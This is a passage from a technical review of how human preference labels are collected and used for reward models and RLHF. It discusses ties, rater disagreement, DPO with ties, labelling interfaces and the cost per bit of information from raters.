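When five raters choose between two sides, at least three always pick the same one, and the rule discards the other ratings. Adding raters therefore makes random choices look more like a real preference. Averaging all the ratings would avoid this.

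The same rule makes the published figures overstate how much the raters agreed. Weighted kappa, which is related to the agreement measure in Metcalf and colleagues' study, was 0.49 for the raters' original answers. It rose to 0.84 after Wang and colleagues kept only the most similar answers for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those answers were far apart. Removing the pairs whose average rating was a tie raised it to 0.88. In total, the filtering removed about 30% of the pairs before training. HelpSteer3-Preference also reports its kappa of 0.89 after this kind of filtering.

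Forced choices can still reveal preferences that other formats miss. The raters had also scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the direct comparison, they preferred one answer overall in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Some of these preferences must reflect real differences too small for a five-point scale, but the table above shows that guessing could have produced many of them.

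### The same pair three days later

None of these collections reports whether raters would give the same answer twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this on a small scale, as part of a study of whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored information about them. The 87 participants used a five-point scale, with "about the same" in the middle, to compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. After filtering, 148 of the 821 judgements (18%) were ties.

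Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". This difference is in the expected direction, but could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. Some of the changes were switches to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

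If ties are ignored, raters would repeat their answers 68% of the time if each answer matched their usual preference about 80% of the time. The corresponding match rates are 85% for "much better" and 71% for "slightly better". If the errors are random, a strong preference then provides about 0.38 bits of information and a slight one 0.13, although both require the same reading time.

Inconsistency also limits how well any reward model can score on a test made of single answers. A model that always predicted each person's usual preference would match only about 80% of their answers, so a score of 70 to 75% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

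### Carelessness, closeness and taste

Two raters may disagree because one was careless, because the answers are nearly equal, or because the raters want different things. A careless rating should be discarded, and nearly equal answers should get similar scores. A difference in taste is information about the raters that a single score per answer can't represent.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement in MultiPref and in the separate scores from HelpSteer2, the collection that HelpSteer2-Preference builds on. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every answer was a tie or a slight preference. This covered 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They then read samples of these pairs and recorded what the raters could have disagreed about. A pair could have several causes:

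| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and a reader could reasonably prefer either.

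That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. All ten of Zhang and colleagues' categories describe the request or the answers. None covers careless raters or answers of equal merit, so the method couldn't have found that either was common. A difference in length between two answers also doesn't show that a rater has a lasting preference for short ones, since the same person might choose differently on another day and the researchers did not ask anyone to judge a pair twice.

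Strength labels are better evidence of whether raters disagree because the answers are close in quality. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, at least one rater strongly preferred one answer and at least one other strongly preferred the other. Near-ties should rarely produce such strong opposing preferences, so these disagreements probably reflect differences in taste or a rater missing a serious error. These pairs make up about 28% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 63% in HelpSteer2. Closeness is still a plausible explanation for many of the others.

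Obvious carelessness seems to be less common, though estimates vary with the definition. In 1.9% of PreferRead judgements, raters moved the mouse over fewer than 10% of the words. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements, or 16%, for failed attention checks, incomplete answers or other unusual behaviour. Neither figure includes people who read everything but thought little about it.

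Comparing how often people agree with each other and with their own earlier choices gives a rough idea of how much taste matters. PreferRead's raters matched the original label on 59% of pairs, while people in the repeat test matched their own earlier choice on 68%. If those figures applied to the same pairs, most of the disagreement between two people would also appear between two answers from one person. The texts and answer buttons differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Asking the same raters to judge MultiPref's diverging pairs again would show how much of their disagreement comes from taste.

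Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores. The average gap between the model's scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they were divided and 0.86 when most called a tie. The researchers describe the model as treating divided pairs like agreed ones, although the gap for divided pairs was about midway between the other two.

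One proposed reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. A gap of less than 0.5 between two scores drawn from these ranges counts as a tie, a gap of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and a larger one as a strong preference. Training adjusts the model so that its predicted share of each outcome matches the share among raters' answers, so ties and minority votes both count. On MultiPref, this model predicted preferences about as accurately as an ordinary one (66.4% compared with 66.3%). Given one pair of answers that strongly divided raters and one that didn't, it would identify the divisive pair about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model. This is still too unreliable for sorting individual pairs.

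### What a draw in an arena means

Arenas borrow their rating systems from games such as chess, where a draw suggests that two players are about equally strong. After a draw, the system lowers the higher rating and raises the lower one. Tang and colleagues doubt that this makes sense for language models, because a strong model and a weak one will both get an easy question right, such as what the capital of France is.

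They went through the votes in order and predicted each result, including draws, from the ratings so far. They then repeated this without changing any ratings after a draw. Prediction accuracy rose by a relative average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. On votes about search tools, for instance, Bradley-Terry's accuracy went from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random had almost no effect, so the improvement came from ignoring draws.

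Tang and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of votes on other prompts were draws, for example, about 48% on the easiest prompts would be. Draws were not significantly more or less likely on prompts with middling ratings. The gap between the ratings of the two models being compared also made no significant difference, except that draws were slightly rarer in the tenth of pairings with the largest gaps.

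This can be true even though *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found more ties between evenly matched models. In a single vote, the prompt matters more than which models are being compared. Averaging many votes for each pair of models removes the variation between prompts and leaves the effect of the models, which can be consistent but small.

Raters can also be right to call two answers a draw when the models that wrote them differ in ability. Two correct answers to an easy question are about equally good, and a reward model should learn to score them alike. Tang and colleagues' result is a reason to be careful with draws when ranking models, but not to discard them when training a reward model.

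Counting "both good" and "both bad" votes separately would better test whether draws come mainly from easy prompts. If they do, "both good" votes should be concentrated on easy prompts, and "both bad" votes should be more common on hard ones.

### Keeping, weighting or dropping weak preferences

Meta used the strength labels for *Llama 2* by adding a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\left(R_{\text{chosen}}-R_{\text{rejected}}-m\right)$$

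where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve. The margin was 1 for "significantly better" and fell in equal steps to 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". A larger version ran from 3 to 0. Even with a margin of 0, an unsure answer trains the model as if the rater had a real preference. If the two scores start level, an unsure answer in the smaller version widens the gap about two thirds as much as a "significantly better" one.

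The margins raised overall accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% with the smaller margin and 62.9% with the larger. The larger margin raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but accuracy on unsure pairs stayed between 54% and 55%, not far above guessing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank at larger scale, and that most developers reduce graded answers to a winner and a loser.

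In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used preference strength another way, multiplying each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, as if the clearest pairs appeared three times in the data. Their reward model scored 92.7% on the RewardBench test, compared with 91.5% for both ordinary training and training with margins. They had already removed the pairs averaging to equal, so the experiment doesn't show whether that removal helped. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained on only the 291 "much better" pairs, about a third of its data, and didn't report results for a model trained on all of it.

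Dropping close pairs is also common in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that Llama 3's developers used only pairs marked "better" or "significantly better" for DPO. *Less is More* (2025) estimated the gap in quality between the two answers in each pair in three widely used datasets. Many gaps were close to zero, and DPO learned much more slowly from those pairs.

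Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue that close pairs are useful with a training method other than DPO. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by language models, and about half of the pairs differed by less than one point. DPO did worse when trained on 5,000 close pairs than on 5,000 clear ones. This may be because DPO can make both answers, including the better one, less likely when they are similar.

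MixDPO uses DPO for the clear pairs and then trains the model to imitate the better answer in each of the 7,387 closest pairs. It beat ordinary DPO on three benchmarks. But imitation uses only one of the two answers, so the result shows that those answers were good examples to copy, not that the comparison contained useful information. Imitating the rejected answers instead would be a good check, because it should work nearly as well if the pairs are really close.

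### Direct preference optimisation with ties

Chen and colleagues built ties into DPO itself. DPO treats the language model as its own reward model, with the reward of an answer defined as

$$r=\beta\log\frac{\text{probability under the model being trained}}{\text{probability under the original model}}$$

and normally puts the difference between two rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. Chen and colleagues replaced that formula with each of the two tie models from the second section, Rao and Kupper's threshold model and Davidson's. They set both so that equally good answers tie half the time, which corresponds to a threshold of about 1.1.

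The table shows the effect of each label when the first answer already leads by 2, for a training step of size one that adjusts the lead directly:

| Label | Bradley-Terry | Threshold | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wins | 2.12 | 2.29 | 2.27 |
| Tie | 1.62 (half-and-half label) | 1.33 | 1.77 |
| Second answer wins | 1.12 | 1.04 | 1.27 |

A tie reduces the lead under all three rules, most strongly under the threshold model, where ties become rare as the gap grows.

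In the translation experiments, a language model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them. The translations with the highest and lowest scores formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. In a third experiment, on summaries, the ties were the pairs with the closest scores after a first round of DPO.

Adding tied pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO's results worse in all three experiments. The tie-aware versions did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they changed the original model less. At the same distance from the original model, they did better.

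They were also better at recognising ties. In one test on new translation pairs, ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs identified 87% of clear pairs but 33% of ties. When ties were added to its training, it identified 72% of clear pairs and 62% of ties. The threshold version identified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties.

When Chen and colleagues added ties to ordinary DPO, they labelled the translation with the marginally higher score as the winner. Their experiment therefore shows the damage from naming winners in close pairs. It doesn't test the obvious alternative, the half-and-half label, which is much easier to adopt than a new formula. The ties also came from automatic scores, whereas people may press "tie" for other reasons, such as finding both answers bad.

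Even so, the best tie-aware models were no better at translating or summarising than the best ones trained without ties. Developers who already have ties from their raters can use them safely with these methods, but the results don't justify paying raters to look for more.

### What carries over from video clips

Close pairs cause much the same problems in text as in video. For example, Chen and colleagues' results fit Metcalf and colleagues' explanation of why ties gave their crowd an early lead.

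Text takes far longer to judge than clips. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average conversation and its two answers total about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. At the reading speed in PreferRead, reading everything takes more than five minutes, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for Christiano and colleagues' clips. Discarding a text pair because the rater was unsure therefore wastes much more work than discarding a pair of clips.

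Making the two options look different is also less helpful for text than for robot clips. Two poems on the same subject can be equally good even if they share hardly a line, and one of two nearly identical solutions to an equation can be wrong because of a single digit. A method such as *SENIOR*, which picks robot clips with clearly different movements, has no simple counterpart for text. DAPPER's approach of learning from people's "can't decide" answers should transfer better, because it doesn't depend on different options being easy to rank.

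Raters can also miss something decisive more easily when reading an answer than when watching a robot. Most people will notice a robot falling over, but they may need to run a search to detect a false claim in an answer's fourth paragraph. HelpSteer3-Preference's guidelines encourage raters to look facts up. A rater who doesn't may feel sure and be wrong, so neither a tie button nor a strength scale would reveal the mistake.

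A robot usually learns one task at a time, while every text query can have a new prompt, so developers can look for clearer comparisons by changing the prompt as well as the answers. Tang and colleagues' results suggest starting with fewer very easy prompts. Harder prompts don't always make comparisons clearer, though, since Meta's raters became less sure even as their prompts became more complex.

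## Measuring effort and the cost per useful comparison

Some queries take far longer than others, so a method that halves the number of queries doesn't always halve the work. Besides the number of queries, researchers report seconds per answer, total hours, clarity ratios, label accuracy, ratings of difficulty and sometimes pay. A method can improve any of these measures while making another worse.

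### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it leaves out | An easy way to improve it, and the price |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | How long each query takes | Show longer clips, which take longer to watch |
| Seconds per answer | Skips, errors and waiting | Hurry the raters, who then make more mistakes |
| Total hours | The quality of the answers | Ask one person per pair instead of several, which makes labels less reliable |
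| Clarity ratio | Wrong answers | Remove the skip button, so that raters guess |
| Label accuracy | Skipped queries and flaws in the answer key | Ask only about obvious pairs, which the reward model can already predict |
| Rated ease | The amount of work and any errors raters don't notice | Ask only about obvious pairs, as above |
| Money | Unpaid effort, if raters earn a fixed sum per pair | Pay per pair, which rewards fast guessing |

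Total hours also depend on what the researchers count. In the main experiment on *FARPLS*, Lyu and colleagues measured average labelling times of 23 and 31 minutes for their two groups. A whole session took 90 to 120 minutes, because it also included instructions, loading times, a survey and an interview. The wait between DAPPER's rounds of queries takes up much of a rater's time only if they have to stay at the screen instead of doing something else.

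### Cost per answer, per correct answer and per bit

Three formulas combine time, clarity and accuracy. Let $t$ be the average number of seconds per query, including skipped queries, $c$ the clarity ratio and $a$ the label accuracy. Then

$$\text{cost per answer}=\frac{t}{c},\qquad \text{cost per correct answer}=\frac{t}{ca},\qquad \text{cost per bit}=\frac{t}{c\,(1-H(a))}$$

Here $H(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$ is binary entropy, the uncertainty that remains about which clip is better after the rater answers. An answer therefore provides one bit if raters are always right and zero bits if they only guess.

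In Mu and colleagues' human test on the walking task, the clarity ratio was 63.3% for CLARIFY and 53.3% for OPRL, and the accuracy was 87.1% and 66.7%. Assuming 7 seconds per query, the average that Kadokawa and colleagues measured for DAPPER, the costs are:

| Cost in seconds | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Per answer | 11 | 13 |
| Per correct answer | 13 | 20 |
| Per bit | 25 | 161 |

OPRL costs 19% more than CLARIFY per answer, but more than six times as much per bit of information. A third of the answers to OPRL's queries were wrong, and an answer carries only 0.08 bits at that error rate.

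The time per bit is very sensitive to accuracy, which varied between the three runs of each method. Moving accuracy up or down by one standard deviation gives a range of 14 to 46 seconds for CLARIFY and 96 to 315 seconds for OPRL. CLARIFY takes less time throughout these ranges, but the sixfold difference is approximate.

The cost per correct answer is a seriously flawed measure because guessing lowers it. On the closest pairs in Kadokawa and colleagues' experiment, if participants had flipped a coin instead of pressing "can't decide", the cost per correct answer would have fallen from 22 to 11 seconds. The cost per bit would have risen from 63 to 167 seconds, because the learner can't distinguish lucky right answers from the others.

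#### Where the formulas can mislead

The 7 seconds come from a different task, in which participants also had a reference video to look at. If both methods take the same time per query, an error in $t$ changes both totals by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. Skips could change that ratio, because the drift-diffusion model predicts that people take longest over close pairs, and a skip may therefore take longer than an answer. If answers took 5 seconds and skips took 12, one bit of information would take 27 seconds to collect with CLARIFY and 190 with OPRL. If skips were faster than answers, the gap would narrow.

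A correct label may also add no new information. The formula assumes that the learner starts with even odds on the two clips. Suppose the reward model could already predict the better clip in each of CLARIFY's answered pairs with justified 90% confidence. An answer would then add 0.17 bits instead of 0.44, and each bit would take 64 seconds. OPRL's queries may lose less of their value, because it selects pairs on which the copies of the reward model disagree. OPRL would still take longer per bit than CLARIFY, but only by a factor of 2.5.

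The formula also gives skips no value, although CLARIFY and DAPPER both learn from them, and it treats errors on near-ties and obvious pairs as equally harmful. Its accuracy figure depends on an answer key, which has the problems described earlier. The cost per bit is therefore most useful for comparing methods on the same task with the same raters. It could also provide the conversion rate between seconds and bits that Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule requires.

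### What raters earn

For PreferRead, de Langis and colleagues paid each person $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of chatbot answers. That is 30 cents per judgement, or 90 cents per pair, because three people judged each one. Pay for all 1,000 pairs in the dataset came to $900, before any platform fees.

De Langis and colleagues chose each person's ten pairs to average 300 to 350 words, so that everyone had a similar amount to read. At the reading speeds they measured, ten pairs take around 18 minutes, so the pay is about $10 an hour, not counting the tutorial. The researchers recommend adjusting the pay when using mouse tracking, because it can slow people's reading.

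PreferRead's raters matched the original labels 59% of the time, the rate expected if two people each picked the better answer 71% of the time and made errors independently. On that assumption, each correct answer cost 42 cents and each bit of information cost about $2.24. These estimates may be too high because they count every difference in taste as an error.

Taking the majority answer of three raters would increase accuracy from 71% to 80%, but it would raise the cost per bit to about $3.26. Keeping only the majority label discards the difference between a unanimous pair and a 2–1 split, which is information the buyer has paid for. Getting one judgement each on three times as many pairs would be better value for training, if the developer has enough pairs. The extra raters are still useful for finding where people disagree.

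Discarded answers also raise the cost of each useful comparison. Yuan and colleagues filtered their crowdsourced answers in two rounds. If a developer paid 90 cents per pair and then removed 30% of the pairs, as happened with HelpSteer2-Preference, each remaining pair would cost $1.29.

Robot clips are quicker to judge, but the sessions can include a lot of other paid time. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave each participant a €30 voucher for about two hours. At that rate, €15 an hour, CLARIFY's 25 seconds per bit would cost 10 cents and OPRL's 161 seconds would cost 67 cents. Participants spent only 42 minutes of the session giving feedback, and the rest went on training, a questionnaire, an interview and waiting for the robot to learn. The pay per hour of actual feedback was therefore about €43,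 which would raise the costs to 30 cents and €1.91.

The pay scheme also determines who pays for the time spent on a hard query. With hourly pay, a rater who thinks for a minute before skipping costs the developer a minute's wages. With a fixed price per pair, the developer pays the same however long the rater takes, and the rater's hourly earnings fall. Raters can protect their earnings by guessing, which may raise the developer's cost per bit of information even when each label is cheap.

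### Extra information on the screen

*FARPLS* tries to improve the answers by helping raters see what differs between two videos. In the first study by Lyu and colleagues, participants had trouble deciding what to judge by, missed small details and got bored. One called the task "incredibly tedious". The system addresses these problems in several ways:

- It groups videos by features such as collisions, speed and path length, and starts with pairs that represent different groups, so that raters quickly see the range of behaviour.
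- Buttons jump to moments such as a collision, or the point at which the robot picks up a can.
- A chart shows the most unusual feature of each video compared with the rest of the collection.
- After about every ten pairs, the system repeats an earlier one. It praises raters who give the same answer as before and suggests a break to those who don't.

Lyu and colleagues gave 21 people this screen and another 21 a plain one with two videos and a progress bar. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeated ones.

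| Average result | Plain screen | *FARPLS* |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.2 |

*FARPLS* made people more consistent but 39% slower. The differences in mental effort and confidence were not significant. Lyu and colleagues report a significant difference in boredom, but they used a one-sided test, and the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

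If raters make random errors at a constant rate and there are no ties, 79% consistency corresponds to 88% accuracy, and 89% consistency to 94% accuracy. At about 12 seconds per pair on the plain screen and 16 on *FARPLS*, collecting one bit of information takes about 25 seconds on the plain screen and 24 on *FARPLS*. The gain in accuracy therefore almost exactly offsets the extra time. *FARPLS* would be the better choice if videos were scarce or wrong answers did lasting damage, but it wouldn't help a developer who only wanted more information per hour.

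Raters got faster over time, and the *FARPLS* group sped up more, so the time gap might narrow in a longer job. But consistency may overstate the gain in quality. A rater who always follows the highlighted feature will be very consistent, even if they would have cared about something else without the highlight. The praise for repeating an answer may also have encouraged people to remember their earlier choices, and the two groups saw their pairs in different orders. Asking people to judge the trained robot's behaviour would show whether the more consistent answers were also closer to what they wanted.

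### Ranking groups of clips

Another way to save time is to get many comparisons from one decision. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called CLRVis, which shows the rater a map of 2,000 moments from a robot's behaviour, with similar moments close together. Hovering over a point shows a still picture. The rater draws loops around groups of similar quality and ranks the groups. CLRVis then assumes that every picture in a higher group beats every picture in a lower one, so ranking four groups of 50 pictures produces 15,000 comparisons.

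Zhang and colleagues report results in seconds of human time, which is more informative than the number of queries. On a task in which a robot arm reaches for a dot, ordinary comparisons took 3,345 seconds to reach their best result, and CLRVis reached it about 2.5 times faster, in 1,330 seconds. Teaching a two-legged robot to stand on its head took 12,489 seconds with ordinary comparisons, and CLRVis was about 7 times faster, at 1,800 seconds.

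Nearly all of those seconds are estimates. Simulated raters gave the answers, and Zhang and colleagues assumed 3 seconds for each ordinary comparison, based on the lower end of Christiano and colleagues' range. People may be faster than that here, because they would compare still pictures, whereas Christiano and colleagues' raters watched clips. At 1.5 seconds per comparison, the savings would shrink to 1.3 and 3.5 times. However, the simulation also favoured the ordinary method, because the simulated rater made mistakes only when ranking groups. A real person tested CLRVis on the reaching task and a swimming task, with results similar to the simulated rater's or better. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the headstand with a person because it would have taken too long, so the largest saving hasn't been tested with a real person.

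Still pictures also limit the method to tasks a rater can judge from a single moment. A picture can show that a robot is standing on its head, but not whether it is halfway through a backflip or falling over.

#### A test with ten experts

Kompatscher and colleagues extended the idea to video clips and tested it with people. Their interface arranges clips in a circular chart, with similar clips in the same branch. The user selects two groups, watches the clips side by side, moves any that don't fit and chooses the better group. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, where copies of the reward model give different predictions, and coloured lines mark comparisons the user has already made.

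Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning taught a one-legged robot to hop, using this group screen and ordinary pairs for 21 minutes each, in varying order. The group screen produced 86.7% more preferences than pairs did, with an error rate of 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The average reward of the trained robots was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, and seven of the ten people trained a better robot with groups. With so few participants, Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the difference in reward is significant.

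A "preference" means something different on each of the two screens. When a user compares a group of eight clips with a group of five, the system draws eight pairs from the two groups and counts eight preferences, although the user made only one decision. If that decision is wrong, several of the labels will probably be wrong too. The group screen yielded about 2.1 times as many bits in the same time, but that estimate assumes all the preferences are independent, so the real gain was probably smaller.

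The researchers' simulations show how far the count can mislead. They normalised rewards across six tasks and compared three simulated users, each limited to the same number of preferences:

| How the simulated user gives preferences | Average normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Pairs chosen by disagreement | 0.58 |
| Groups chosen by disagreement | 0.00 |
| Groups the user finds by exploring | 0.92 |

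With a fixed number of preferences, comparing groups was significantly worse than comparing pairs when the system chose the groups. Groups that the user found did better than pairs, but not significantly. This user was simulated and had an unfair advantage, because it used the true average reward of each group to find an even spread from bad to good. A person would have to discover that spread by watching clips.

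Kompatscher and colleagues also tried an earlier rule that turns every possible pairing across two groups into a preference. With that rule, the robot often got stuck with mediocre behaviour, so they drew fewer pairs. Producing more labels from the same decision can apparently make learning worse.

Participants found the group screen more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. The expert who trained the best robot said that ordinary pairs were "less cognitively demanding", and another preferred them because they offered only three options. The study began with 30 minutes of training on the two screens, longer than either 21-minute labelling task. The group screen therefore suits a few committed experts better than many people who each judge ten pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 clips in a round.

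In their own demonstrations, the researchers taught a robot to do a double backflip with 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, or about 2 seconds per preference. Teaching other robots to stand up and to do the splits took 3.5 and 3.9 seconds per preference, respectively. Christiano and colleagues' raters needed 3 to 5 seconds for an ordinary pair, so only the backflip clearly took less time per preference.

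### Leaving most labels to a model

Developers can also save human effort by having a model answer most queries. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents ROVED, a method that sends only selected pairs to an oracle, a trusted rater that can be a person or a large AI model.

A smaller model labels the pairs first. It converts images and text into lists of numbers and measures how well each frame of a clip matches a description such as "open the door". It then labels the clip with the higher total score as the better one. This takes under 0.009 seconds per query, but the labels are unreliable, and robots trained on them alone failed at the tasks.

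ROVED therefore uses the filter from RIME to check each label against the reward model. RIME ignores labels that are neither plausible enough to keep nor implausible enough to reverse. ROVED instead sends some of the pairs with these labels to the oracle, up to 32 from each batch of 128. The oracle's answers also train two small layers added to the labelling model, which improves its later labels.

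On eight robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50 to 80% fewer oracle queries. When Ghosh and colleagues reused a labelling model from a related task, the reduction rose to between 75 and 90%. In the best case, 2,500 queries achieved the same performance as 25,000. If a person answered the queries at 7 seconds each and was paid €15 an hour, this would cut their work from 49 hours to 5 and the cost from about €730 to €73. These figures exclude the answers used to train the model on the earlier task.

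Choosing which pairs to send to the oracle accounts for only part of ROVED's saving in oracle answers. With randomly chosen pairs, it learned less well than the full method but could still do better than PEBBLE with the same number of oracle answers.

#### Are the uncertain pairs also hard for people?

A model can be unsure because it lacks knowledge that a person has, or because the two clips are nearly equal. Asking a person is well worth their time in the first case, but in the second the person may also be unable to choose. Ghosh and colleagues describe no human raters, so their experiments can't show how often each case occurs.

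In the earlier example of RIME's filter, a largest loss of 0.1 on a trusted answer gave a cutoff probability of about 10%. If the reward model scores two clips equally, either label has a probability of 50%, so ROVED would keep the machine's label and not ask the oracle. The oracle would see only pairs on which the reward model strongly disagrees with the labelling model. If the reward model is right that one clip is much better, people should find those pairs easy.

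But the cutoff changes with the largest loss on a trusted label. If that loss is 1, the same formula puts the cutoff at 61%, before a tolerance term lowers it. Evenly matched pairs could then go to the oracle, and many people would want to skip them. ROVED would behave differently in these two situations, and Ghosh and colleagues don't report which was more common.

Keeping close pairs away from people also has a drawback. The labelling model marks a tie only when two totals are exactly equal, which will almost never happen, so it marks a winner in nearly every close pair. The reward model then trains on many of these labels. Experiments by Metcalf and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues suggest that this can do harm.

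In a bad case, human limits could cancel ROVED's whole saving. Suppose a perfect oracle has to provide 1,000 bits without ROVED and 200 with it. If people answered ordinary queries as well as they answered CLARIFY's, they would have to answer about 3,550 queries to provide the 1,000 bits. If they found ROVED's uncertain pairs as hard as OPRL's, they would have to answer about 4,590 to provide the 200. Their mistakes would also affect the other labels, because ROVED uses oracle answers to adjust the model that produces them.

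Larger models don't remove the problem. Ghosh and colleagues also used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, and ROVED halved the number of queries required. Gemini took about 5 seconds per query, no faster than a person judging short clips, although a developer can run many copies at once. Kadokawa and colleagues' results with GPT-5 correspond to about 0.29 bits per query on DAPPER's pairs but only 0.02 on the baseline's, so close pairs can be too hard for a model as well as a person. GPT-5 also needed special instructions to use "can't decide", so a developer can't rely on a model to skip pairs it can't judge.

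A small experiment could test whether ROVED's selection suits human raters. People would judge a mix of randomly drawn pairs and pairs that ROVED sends to its oracle, with separate buttons for "equal" and "can't tell". If they answered the selected pairs about as quickly and consistently as the random ones, most of the reported saving in queries should carry over to the hours people spend rating.
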